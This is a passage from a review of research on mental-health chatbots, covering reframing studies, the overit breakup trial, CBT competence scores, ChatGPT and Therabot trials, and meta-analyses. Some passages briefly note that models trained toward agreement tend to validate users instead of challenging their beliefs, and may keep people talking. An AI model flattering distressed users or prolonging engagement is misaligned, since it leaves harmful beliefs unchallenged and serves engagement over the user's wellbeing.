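The button let users ask for next steps, more support or a closer fit with their situation. Its effect is the clearest sign in the study that more help from the model made people feel better, although the button didn't significantly improve their ratings of the reframe itself. The question about emotion may have backfired because the model did not use the answer, so people who had just described their sadness got suggestions that didn't reflect it.

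Helpfulness also varied with the problem. Reframes of thoughts about work, like the employee's, scored 3.54 for helpfulness, compared with 3.19 overall. Scores were lower for hopelessness (2.66) and loneliness (2.74). A thought such as "I will never be better" offers few facts to check, and a lonely person may be right that nobody calls. Some users with complicated problems found the suggestions superficial.

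Participants aged 17 or younger also rated their reframes less helpful than average (2.87). When the researchers made the suggestions simpler and more casual, ratings from 13- and 14-year-olds rose by 14%.

Users flagged 301 of the 46,593 suggestions as inappropriate. None of these mentioned suicide or self-harm, but a few dozen repeated the user's negative label for themselves. For example, "I'm a failure" became "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best".

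### GPT-4 compared with trained people

In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 writes better reframes than people trained in reframing. They ran four experiments with 3,740 participants.

Most of the experiments used made-up situations and outside judges. An early version of the work used 18 descriptions of sad, frightening or infuriating events, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can outperform humans at reframing negative situations, study finds*. Other participants rated GPT-4's reframes higher than human-written ones for effectiveness, empathy and novelty. They saw no significant difference in how closely the reframes fitted the original situation, the quality Mental Health America's visitors found most helpful.

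Li and colleagues then offered people a bonus for better reframes. They spent longer on the task, but their reframes were still rated lower than GPT-4's. Telling participants that AI had written a reframe lowered their rating of it, but GPT-4's reframes still scored higher than those written by people.

In one experiment that was closer to real use, participants shared a negative situation of their own with either a person or GPT-4 and rated the reframe they received, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*. GPT-4's reframes again got higher ratings.

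A high rating doesn't show that a reframe will change someone's mood for long. Outside judges aren't upset about the situation and don't have the negative thought to unlearn. Even the person with the problem can only say how convincing the reframe sounds at that moment. The employee may fully believe "one unanswered proposal is unlikely to cost me my job" on Thursday and lie awake on Sunday with the old thought. A false reframe can also get a high rating. A judge who doesn't know about the warning in March would probably give "he's just busy" a good score.

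### A trial after breakups

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, followed people for longer. They recruited 254 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. They randomly assigned 121 to have a single conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit, and 133 to only fill in questionnaires. Few of the breakups were recent. On average they had happened almost 18 months earlier, and nearly a third of participants had a new partner.

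The chatbot, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, goes through four phases. First, it asks what happened and how the person feels. Then it looks for a core belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and explores the evidence for and against it. Next, it asks "what if" questions to bring out other explanations for what happened. Finally, it helps the person put into words what they have realised, and ends the conversation.

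Each time the user sends a message, the software calls the model twice. One call writes the reply, with instructions for the current phase only. The other produces nothing the user sees. It checks the last three exchanges against five milestones:

- the conversation has identified a core belief
- the chatbot has challenged it
- the user has genuinely considered another interpretation
- the user has expressed a new insight
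- the conversation has come to a natural close

The researchers divided the work this way because they expected a single set of instructions to fail. Models follow instructions less reliably as the list grows. Training also pushes them towards agreement, so a model told both to validate the user and to challenge the user's beliefs tends to only validate. Someone who writes "he left because I'm not enough" would get sympathy but keep the belief. In overit, the model challenges beliefs in a separate phase, and another check records whether it has done so.

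Validating and challenging are not completely separate, though, because the same model call writes both the comforting and the challenging replies. The number of messages mostly determines when the phases change, up to a limit of 18 turns. The only firm condition is that the conversation can't leave the second phase until the check has found a core belief, so a user could reach the end without seriously considering another view. The trial did not compare overit with a chatbot on a single set of instructions, so it can't show that the design made a difference.

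Both groups started with similar scores on the Breakup Distress Scale, a 16-item questionnaire, averaging 35.3 in the chatbot group and 36.0 in the group without it. The table gives the average improvement among those who answered each follow-up. A negative effect size means less distress in the chatbot group.

| Follow-up | With overit | Questionnaires only | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | −0.70 |
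| About one month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | −0.26 |

At seven days the difference was between medium and large, which is striking for one short conversation. The researchers had registered this as their main comparison in advance. The difference later shrank, mostly because the comparison group kept recovering while the chatbot group held its gains. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

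The one-month result is less certain. Based on the published averages and their spread, the 2.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a simple comparison doesn't rule out zero difference. The researchers did find a statistically significant advantage using a model that includes the scores from all three time points. But they had not planned this follow-up in advance, and they invited only people who had finished everything on the first day.

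Dropout also weakens the seven-day result. By day seven, 32.7% of participants had left the study (34.7% with the chatbot and 30.8% without). The similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but those who left the chatbot group may have been the ones who disliked the conversation.

The larger problem is that the comparison group had no conversation. The chatbot group spent 20 minutes telling their story and received warm responses, and they may have expected to feel better afterward. Unlike the comparison group, they also saw their distress score presented as a "breakup recovery score". Any of this could have helped even if nobody reframed a belief. In the trial of the relationship chatbot Amanda, the comparison group did a writing exercise of similar length, and the two groups improved by similar amounts.

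The reframing may have mattered. People in the chatbot group were much more likely to report a sudden insight, and those who had one improved more. Statistically, insight accounted for about a third of the benefit. One participant realised that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship". But people who are already improving may also be readier to report an insight, and the question about insight allowed only a yes or no answer. Menzel and colleagues next want to compare overit with a chatbot that offers sympathy without challenging anything, which would directly test whether the reframing matters.

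Some participants found the challenges uncomfortable, while others valued them. A chatbot that challenges people properly may well lose a few points for pleasantness.

### How well chatbots carry out CBT techniques

Reframing a negative thought well when asked is easier than knowing which belief to challenge and when. Hodson and Williamson (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, concluded that models could make reasonable suggestions for spotting and reframing unhelpful thoughts but should not lead the therapy.

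Researchers can test the harder skill by scoring whole sessions on the scales they use for human therapists. One is the Cognitive Therapy Scale (also called the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale), which runs from 0 to 66 and covers general skills, such as warmth, and technical ones, such as guiding a client towards new conclusions. A score of 40 usually counts as competent.

In an early comparison, *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5...*, Acevedo and colleagues (2025) showed 75 mental health professionals and trainees two written sessions, one by ChatGPT-3.5 and one by a human. The human scored consistently higher, according to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025). But with only one session of each, the raters were judging those particular sessions more than chatbot and human therapists in general, and the model was old by the time the results appeared.

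*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, covered many more sessions. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. As in overit, a second model ran in the background, here to signal when the chatbot should move on. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts, and the researchers compared the scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

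Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot averaged 38.1 and the humans 40.3. Only 30 of the 65 sessions reached the threshold of 40. The overall gap was small (d = −0.30), and its size depended on which human studies the researchers used for comparison. The chatbot did not differ significantly from the humans in the six best studies, and it did better than the humans in five studies of medium quality.

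The chatbot scored above the human therapists on empathy, validation and collaboration, but had trouble identifying key beliefs, helping students discover things for themselves and adapting the technique to the individual. For the employee, this could mean a warm conversation that never explores why one unanswered message felt like the end of her career.

The comparison with humans is rough because the raters knew they were reading a chatbot's transcripts, and the scale was made for recordings, where raters can hear tone of voice. Herbener also told Dolan that observable skill is not the same as effectiveness, and that these scales may miss problems particular to models, such as sycophancy.

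A GPT-4o chatbot showed a similar weakness with another CBT technique, behavioural activation, in which depressed people plan activities that may lift their mood. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 sessions between the chatbot and simulated patients. The chatbot completed all seven phases in every session, and ten clinicians gave it an average of 4.03 out of 6 for carrying out the technique, where 3 counts as satisfactory. They mainly criticised its clinical reasoning, because it didn't properly consider whether a planned activity was suitable or feasible for the patient. The simulated patients were often very compliant, so this weakness would probably show more with real ones.

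Adding software for clinical reasoning to a general-purpose model may help. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 227 people to a session with a human CBT therapist, a general-purpose model or the same model with the added software. Clinicians who didn't know which was which scored the models with the software 43% higher than the models alone, and also above the human therapists. Users, however, rated sessions with the software about the same as those with human therapists. The company Limbic makes the software and ran the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

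### Does the user learn the skill?

In therapy, clients are supposed to learn to reframe thoughts on their own. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* that long-term well-being requires people to regulate their own emotions, which a single empathic reply doesn't achieve. If the employee gets a good reframe from a chatbot on Thursday but needs another for the next unanswered email, the chatbot has helped her, but she hasn't learned how to reframe the thought herself.

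Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, built a chatbot that leaves the reframing to the user. It runs on GPT-4o and asks 11 questions. The first seven separate the trigger, thought, feeling and behaviour. The last four ask whether the trigger justifies such a strong reaction, how it might look as a challenge rather than a threat, what other perspectives are possible and how the user might react next time. The researchers let the chatbot acknowledge an answer or ask for more detail, but told it not to give advice or suggest a reframe.

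One hundred employees of a large American technology company completed a session about stress at work, taking 23 minutes on average. Their stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a 5-point scale, and they came to see stress as somewhat less harmful. Their ratings of how demanding the situation felt and how well they could cope did not change significantly. This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, and the researchers had no record of people who gave up. The lack of a comparison group matters because, in the breakup trial, 68.5% of the people who never talked to the chatbot also had lower distress a week later.

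Some participants did reframe their own thoughts during the conversations. One, who started out angry at unsupportive colleagues, wrote near the end that they might be burnt out on the role. Another, nervous about presenting in a foreign language, decided to use automatic captions and build in pauses for questions. But one participant complained of too much validation and said of the chatbot, "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

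Questions can also lead people to the wrong answer. Asking the employee to see her situation as a challenge rather than a threat helps if only the proposal is at stake. But if she has had a written warning, the threat is real, and the question draws her attention away from it.

Researchers don't yet know whether practice with such a chatbot builds a lasting skill. In the 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, 67% of users said the exercise had taught them how to deal with future negative thoughts. But the explanations of thinking traps, which were meant to teach the skill, did not increase how much people felt they had learned. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would give people a new upsetting thought some weeks later and ask them to reframe it without help. The Swiss trainees who reflected on their work faced a test of this kind, and their writing returned almost to its starting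 level once they no longer had the chatbot.

People who were more upset at the start of Sharma and colleagues' exercise saw their emotions ease by 2.1 points, compared with 1.0 for calmer users, though they also had more room to improve. Yet they found their reframes less helpful and felt they had learned less about handling such thoughts in future (3.14 against 3.57 out of 5).

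## Do chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

A chatbot may ease one bad evening by helping someone see a problem differently, but depression and anxiety last for weeks or months. Most AI trials that measured them with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 tested chatbots built for therapy. Only a few included the general-purpose chatbots that most people turn to.

### ChatGPT in trials

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with a therapy app and with no treatment. The 147 participants were English-speaking adults, mostly in the United States and Canada, who were not in psychiatric treatment. The researchers asked 60 of them to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused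 therapy, which looks for a small next step instead of analysing the causes of a problem. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini when free users reached their message limit. The table gives effect sizes compared with no treatment. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms, except in the last row, where a positive number means better well-being.

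| Outcome | ChatGPT | ChatMind |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Depression severity and interference with daily life (ODSIS) | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Only the two PHQ-9 results were statistically significant. Scores fell by about 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no treatment. Kuta and colleagues note that this is less than the roughly 3.3 points usually considered clinically important. Because this is an average, some people may have improved by much more and others not at all.

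The ChatGPT result is also less certain than the ChatMind one. Kuta and colleagues planned the ChatMind comparisons in advance and corrected them for the number of tests, since one of several results may look significant by chance. They treated the comparison of ChatGPT with no treatment as exploratory and did not correct it. Its P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if ChatGPT had no effect) was 0.02. A simple correction for four outcomes, multiplying the P value by four, would raise it to 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

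ChatGPT's advantage on the second depression questionnaire was close to zero, which is another reason for caution. Well-being barely changed, and a British trial of personal advice from chatbots also found no lasting gain in well-being.

Many participants also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 55 of the 147 did not complete the final questionnaire, but one of its tables lists 76 dropouts. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay. The statistical model uses everyone's first answers, but it can't fully make up for missing final ones if, for example, disappointed users were the most likely to leave.

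The researchers recruited participants through online advertisements, emails and notifications in VOS, a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. The only reward was free access to ChatMind after the trial. People who join on those terms probably already like such apps, which could have made the results for both chatbots look better.

ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any outcome. On the PHQ-9, the difference between them was almost zero (d = −0.03). The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The researchers had sized this pilot trial for a very large effect of 1.24. A simple comparison would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2.

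A larger trial did find a difference between a specialised chatbot and ChatGPT. Zhu, Gu and colleagues randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms to one of four groups for 28 days (*Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, preprint, August 2026). One group used Nancy, a chatbot built on PsyLLM, a language model specialised for counselling. The other three used ChatGPT, read an e-book about mental health or joined a waitlist.

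By the end, Nancy's users scored 2.13 points lower on the PHQ-9 than ChatGPT's users (d = 0.44) and 2.95 points lower than the waitlist. This suggests that ChatGPT's users scored only about 0.8 points lower than the waitlist. On the GAD-7, Nancy's users scored 1.58 points lower than ChatGPT's users and 1.90 lower than the waitlist, so ChatGPT's advantage over the waitlist was about 0.3 points.

These differences are small. Judging by the published confidence intervals, an advantage of 0.8 points would have a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way, so it is consistent with no effect. It corresponds to an effect size of about 0.17, well under half of what Kuta and colleagues found.

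Nancy beat the e-book by 5.81 points, far more than it beat the waitlist, so people with the e-book must have ended up nearly 3 points worse off than people who got nothing. This makes the whole trial harder to interpret, because an e-book about mental health is unlikely to cause that much depression. Perhaps people who had hoped for a chatbot were disappointed, or dropout affected the groups differently. The groups also didn't differ significantly in positive or negative feelings, which is surprising given such large differences in depression.

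Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT as about equally empathic (35.49 and 34.92). If Nancy did reduce symptoms more, a warmer tone is unlikely to be the reason.

### Therabot and how to read its effect size

The best-known trial of a purpose-built system tested Therabot, which a laboratory at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019. Its developers trained a language model on therapy dialogues that drew on CBT and that experts had written or selected. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder; 106 got Therabot and 104 went on a waitlist. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

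On average, participants sent Therabot 260 messages and spent about six hours with it, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. They rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

Dartmouth's announcement of the trial, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports an average reduction of 51% in depression scores. This figure covers only the Therabot group. The Mental Elf's independent appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, also gives the figures for the waitlist group.

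| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 |

By week eight, people who were only waiting had improved by more than half as much as those with Therabot. The chatbot's own contribution is the difference between the columns, about 3.5 points at four weeks. The standard deviation of the changes was about 6.1 in both groups, which gives

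d = (6.13 − 2.63) ÷ 6.1 ≈ 0.58

So the average Therabot user improved more than about 72% of the waitlist. At eight weeks, the same sum gives 0.62.

The trial's own paper, by Heinz and colleagues, reports effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression. The gap comes from the method. Instead of comparing averages, the researchers fitted a model that treats questionnaire scores as ordered steps and estimates how much Therabot raises the odds of moving to a lower step. They then converted the odds into an effect size. The standard conversion is

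d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

so a d of 0.85 corresponds to odds about 4.7 times as high. The model also gives each person their own general level of symptoms. This removes stable differences between people from the spread, and dividing by a smaller spread tends to produce a larger d. Both calculations describe the same 3.5 points. The figure of 0.58 is the fairer one to put beside the 0.44 for ChatGPT in Kuta and colleagues' trial, though the participants there were not selected for having a disorder.

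Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more with Therabot than on the waitlist, with effect sizes of 0.84 and 0.82 at four weeks. Only seven people left the study, which is unusually few for an app.

In a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, psychologist Linda Michaels objected that the people who developed the chatbot also tested it, and that they compared it with doing nothing. She points out that talking about one's problems usually helps, even to a pet or a journal. The Dartmouth researchers call their results comparable to those of outpatient therapy, but no group in their study received therapy, so the comparison relies on studies of other patients. The CTBH summary calls for a future trial with an active control and a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

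### A larger and longer trial in Mexico

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (2026), Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez tested a commercial app, Mindsurf, on far more people and for much longer. Mindsurf combines a chatbot trained in CBT techniques with a mood diary, self-assessments and guided exercises. The economists work at the University of Texas at Austin and declared no conflicts of interest. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the study.

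The study included 1,964 Mexican women aged 18 to 50 who had at least mild distress and no postgraduate education, and whose households were not among the better-off. Half got the app immediately, and the other half got it after six months.

Over the six months, women with the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better than those without it on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. The effect on depression alone was 0.31 standard deviations after one month and 0.27 after six, while the effect on anxiety was about 0.20 throughout. Among women with the app, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it.

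Mindsurf lowered depression by about 1.5 points, less than half the published 3.5-point gap for Therabot. The Mindsurf researchers compare their result with a similar drop for Therabot, but they take that figure from an earlier version of the Dartmouth study. The women in Mexico who were given Mindsurf had milder symptoms on average, though, and many hardly used the app.

Use of the app fell quickly, from 82% of the women offered it in the first week to 36% after two months and about 10% after six. On average, they used it for about four hours in total. Yet the benefit lasted, which suggests that some women learned habits they could keep up without the app. The women offered the app slept about ten minutes longer a night, exercised slightly more, and practised things it recommended more often.

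A second random assignment supports this explanation. After three months, the researchers ended full access for some of the women and extended it for others. The extension raised use by 39% but brought no further improvement. This is a hint that, for someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening, later conversations may add little to the benefit of the early ones.

Women who had the app were also 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the past month, an increase of about five percentage points. The researchers calculate that the extra therapy explains only a small part of the improvement. Unlike the Saudi survey of AI use and help-seeking, this experiment can show cause and effect, at least for an app that teaches CBT and can direct people to a therapist.

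Participants might have reported feeling better to please the researchers. To test this, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of the women what the study was expected to find, and this did not make the effects larger. The check doesn't rule out a placebo effect, in which women felt better because they expected the app to help. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effects of the exercises and the mood diary.

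### Two company studies

Two other studies show how much a result depends on the participants and the comparison. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Flourish, an app whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It suggests short activities such as thanking a friend or writing down three good things. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third researcher advises the company and holds shares in it.

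Researchers randomly assigned 486 American students to the app or a waitlist for six weeks in autumn 2024. Students with the app reported more positive feelings, greater resilience and less loneliness, but the effects were small. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The researchers suggest this was because the students, who were not selected for having symptoms, had little room to improve and used the app only lightly. ChatGPT's many users with mild, everyday worries may be more like these students than like Therabot's patients.

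The figures for Ash, a chatbot from Slingshot AI, look much better. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 users with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Over ten weeks, their average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 to 10.2, an effect size of 0.93. Hull works for Slingshot AI, and the data come from the company's monitoring of its app.

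Unlike the others, this effect size measures the change from start to finish, because the study had no comparison group. It therefore includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. People on Therabot's waitlist started with roughly the same level of depression as Ash users and improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without a chatbot, compared with 5.3 points in ten weeks for Ash users. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison leaves little improvement that one could confidently credit to Ash.

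Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement exceeds published estimates of spontaneous recovery and placebo effects, but their sample makes this hard to accept. They reviewed the records of 1,808 users and analysed only the 305 who met the criteria and had answered at least one follow-up questionnaire. This leaves out people who tried Ash, disliked it and never came back. About a third of the 305 were also taking psychiatric medication, and nearly a quarter were in psychotherapy. Even in this favourable sample, the researchers classed 48% as non-responders, whose symptoms hardly changed.

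People who used Ash more tended to improve more, except among non-responders. More conversation may help, or people who feel better may be more willing to continue. The experiment in Mexico tested this by extending access, and more use brought no extra benefit.

### What the pooled results show

The most relevant meta-analysis, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), pooled 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generate their own replies. The effect size across all outcomes was 0.30, barely distinguishable from zero. It was 0.49 for depression and 0.43 for anxiety, but the anxiety result was not statistically significant.

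Three other reviews include older or narrower kinds of chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (November 2025) covers adolescents and young adults. The other two are *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (June 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (November 2026). For comparison, the American Psychoanalytic Association's review, *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, cites a meta-analysis of 176 trials of mental health apps, only 5% of which used chatbots. In the table, positive numbers mean less depression.

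| Review | Trials pooled for depression | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbots that generate their replies, 12 results | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.96 |
| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* | Chatbots of all kinds, young people, 17 comparisons | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | AI chatbots, 11 trials | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |
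| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | CBT chatbots, 10 studies | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| APsA | Mental health apps of all kinds | 0.28 | Not given |

The average effects for depression are similar, just under the conventional 0.5 for a medium effect. Reviews on the same subject tend to include many of the same trials, so this agreement is only limited reassurance. The averages for anxiety differ. The review of CBT chatbots found practically no effect (0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 participants, while Zhang and colleagues found an effect of 0.43, though that estimate is uncertain.

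The trials' results vary greatly. Zhang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall. For depression, it ran from −0.51 to 1.54, or from a noticeable worsening to a very large improvement. The average of such different results is a poor forecast for any particular chatbot.

The trials were of poor quality. The reviewers rated five of the 14 at high risk of bias from flaws such as missing data and selective reporting, found some concerns with the other nine and rated none at low risk. Statistically significant results were also about 3.5 times as likely to be published as other results. This normally suggests that the true effect is smaller than the estimate, but the reviewers' correction slightly raised the estimate and made it much less certain, so it is weak evidence about the size of the true effect.

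The pooled trials also provide limited evidence about ChatGPT. Three of the 14 used it, and in two of those it gave patients information about knee surgery or anaesthesia. Feeling less nervous before an operation because a chatbot has explained the anaesthetic is very different from recovering from depression.

Zhang and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots meant for company or emotional support than for those meant for a specific task. They counted the surgery and language-learning chatbots as task-oriented, so the comparison partly reflects what the chatbots were for and doesn't necessarily favour open-ended conversation with ChatGPT.

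*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, August 2026), a review of general-purpose models, found 66 studies. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 analysed existing records, and only seven collected new data as people used the models. The reviewers could pool results only for how accurately models detect conditions such as depression, so their meta-analysis does not estimate whether talking to a model reduces symptoms. They rated the certainty of the evidence as generally low and concluded that "broad accessibility should not be mistaken for clinical readiness". They also excluded self-help outside clinical care, which is how most people use chatbots for support.

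### Do these results apply to ordinary use of ChatGPT?

Most of the favourable evidence comes from purpose-built chatbots, but people who hear that "AI therapy works" may assume this applies to the chatbot already on their phone. Therabot's researchers warned that companion chatbots may be engaging but "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical-level symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

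The most visible difference is human supervision. Dartmouth's staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is roughly one intervention per thousand messages from participants. Heinz, the trial's lead researcher, told the university that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

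The other companies also had people review some conversations. Software flagged 76 of 7,493 Ash sessions for risk, and a clinician reviewed those. Trained staff read flagged conversations in Flourish, and Mindsurf has professionals review a sample of its chats.

Such rare interventions probably had little effect on the average depression score, but they may have prevented serious harm to a few people. A supervised trial can therefore estimate the average benefit fairly well and still make an unsupervised chatbot look safer than it is. Participants may also have felt cared for because they knew researchers were watching.

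Specialised training and structure may also matter. Nancy beat ChatGPT by 0.44, while ChatMind and ChatGPT performed similarly. These results could still be compatible, because an advantage of 0.44 just fits within the confidence interval from Kuta and colleagues' small trial. The systems also differ, since Nancy has a specialised model, whereas ChatMind relies mainly on instructions and software around a general one. The evidence leans towards some benefit from specialisation, but mostly because of one trial with a puzzling e-book group.

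Kuta and colleagues also gave their ChatGPT users more structure than most people have. Participants had a schedule of nine conversations, got reminder emails twice a week and had to confirm that they had done the task. An ordinary user may open ChatGPT only when they feel worst. All nine ChatGPT conversations were completed by 38 of 60 people, compared with 17 of 44 for ChatMind, a specialised chatbot that required a promotional code and followed a fixed format. ChatGPT may therefore have an advantage over specialised chatbots in keeping people using it long enough to benefit.

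Trials also leave out many of the people who use chatbots in real life. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The Ash study excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. The chatbot users at the German clinic included people with suicidal thoughts, whom the tr averages don't cover.

For people with milder problems, it is mainly unclear how much of the benefit comes from the chatbot itself. In almost every trial in this section that found lower depression with a chatbot than without one, the comparison group did nothing or waited. The exception was the Nancy trial, where the comparison group read an e-book. The trial of the breakup chatbot overit also used a group that did nothing or waited. With that kind of comparison, some of the benefit could be a placebo effect. Hull and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated this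 effect at 0.28 for digital treatments of anxiety. ChatGPT's effect on anxiety in Kuta and colleagues' trial was about the same size, and the overall effect found in Mexico was close to it.

In the Amanda trial, the chatbot had almost no advantage over a guided writing exercise. The trial did not measure depression on the PHQ-9, but it suggests that chatbots look better against a waitlist than they would against a good worksheet or a notebook. Waitlist comparisons are still informative for someone with neither a therapist nor a worksheet, who might otherwise do nothing.

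### Trials of models that no longer exist

ChatGPT keeps changing, so even a perfect trial can only test the version available at the time. Kuta and colleagues' participants talked to GPT-4o between November 2024 and early 2025, and the paper appeared in April 2026. OpenAI has since replaced that model. Zhang and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2025, so their meta-analysis covers even older systems, including some that predate ChatGPT.

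Results from trials of older chatbots don't necessarily set a minimum for newer ones, because newer models may not be better at everything. Leung and colleagues point out that newer models remember more of a conversation and can reason in steps, so some old weaknesses may have shrunk, but updates may also bring new risks. In their pooled results, GPT-4 detected 83% of people with a condition, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5. But it correctly cleared only 77% of people without one, compared with 96% for the older model. These estimates are very uncertain, and the models were given different tests, but they show why improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee improvement on another. Similarly, a newer model could be better at spotting a distorted thought but more likely to keep someone talking, with an unpredictable effect on their mood.

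Some findings should remain true for longer than others as chatbots change. People on waitlists improve whichever model the other group uses, and the Mexican women's better sleep didn't depend on continued access to the app. But Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT could disappear or double the next time either is updated.

Faster trials would help researchers evaluate new models. Angelucci and colleagues sent their participants a weekly WhatsApp message asking them to choose a happy, neutral or sad face. After one week, the share choosing the happy face was 10 percentage points higher among women with the app, and after four to six weeks the gap was about 20 points. Choosing a face is a crude measure of depression, and women with the app were less likely to reply, but researchers could use it to decide within a month whether a new model deserves a full trial.

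## How readily do people follow a chatbot's personal advice, and why?

In a British trial, about three-quarters of the people who got personal advice from GPT-4o said weeks later that they had followed it. That figure alone doesn't show that they trusted the chatbot too much, because the advice may have been good.

### What counts as over-trust

Over-trust means relying on a chatbot's output more than its reliability on that question warrants. Someone who accepts its suggestion to keep regular bedtimes without checking it trusts the chatbot a lot, but that trust is deserved because the advice is standard and sound. The same person may over-trust the chatbot by believing its explanation of why their sister has stopped calling, which is based on only one side of the story. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because it came from a machine.

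How reliable advice needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose the advice has a probability p of being right, brings a benefit B if it is right and does harm H if it is wrong. Following it without further checks pays off on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (B + H)

If going to bed earlier could do a tenth as much harm as good, a chatbot's advice to do so is worth following when it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 80% for advice to resign from a job, if the possible harm is four times the possible benefit. A person who relies on the chatbot equally for both decisions may be over-trusting it on the second.

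Researchers can measure whether people follow a chatbot's advice by asking them what they did. Measuring whether personal advice is reliable is harder, because a question like whether someone should have left their partner has no answer to check against. Some experiments avoid this problem by using puzzles with known answers, but they don't test personal advice.

### The British trial

The trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. In July 2025, each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it, and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

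The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight received personal advice from versions of the chatbot that differed in three ways:

- It had either detailed safety instructions or minimal ones.
- It gave either specific, practical steps or general advice.
- It either had or lacked access to the participant's personal details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem.

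The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to say how they felt and whether they had followed the advice.

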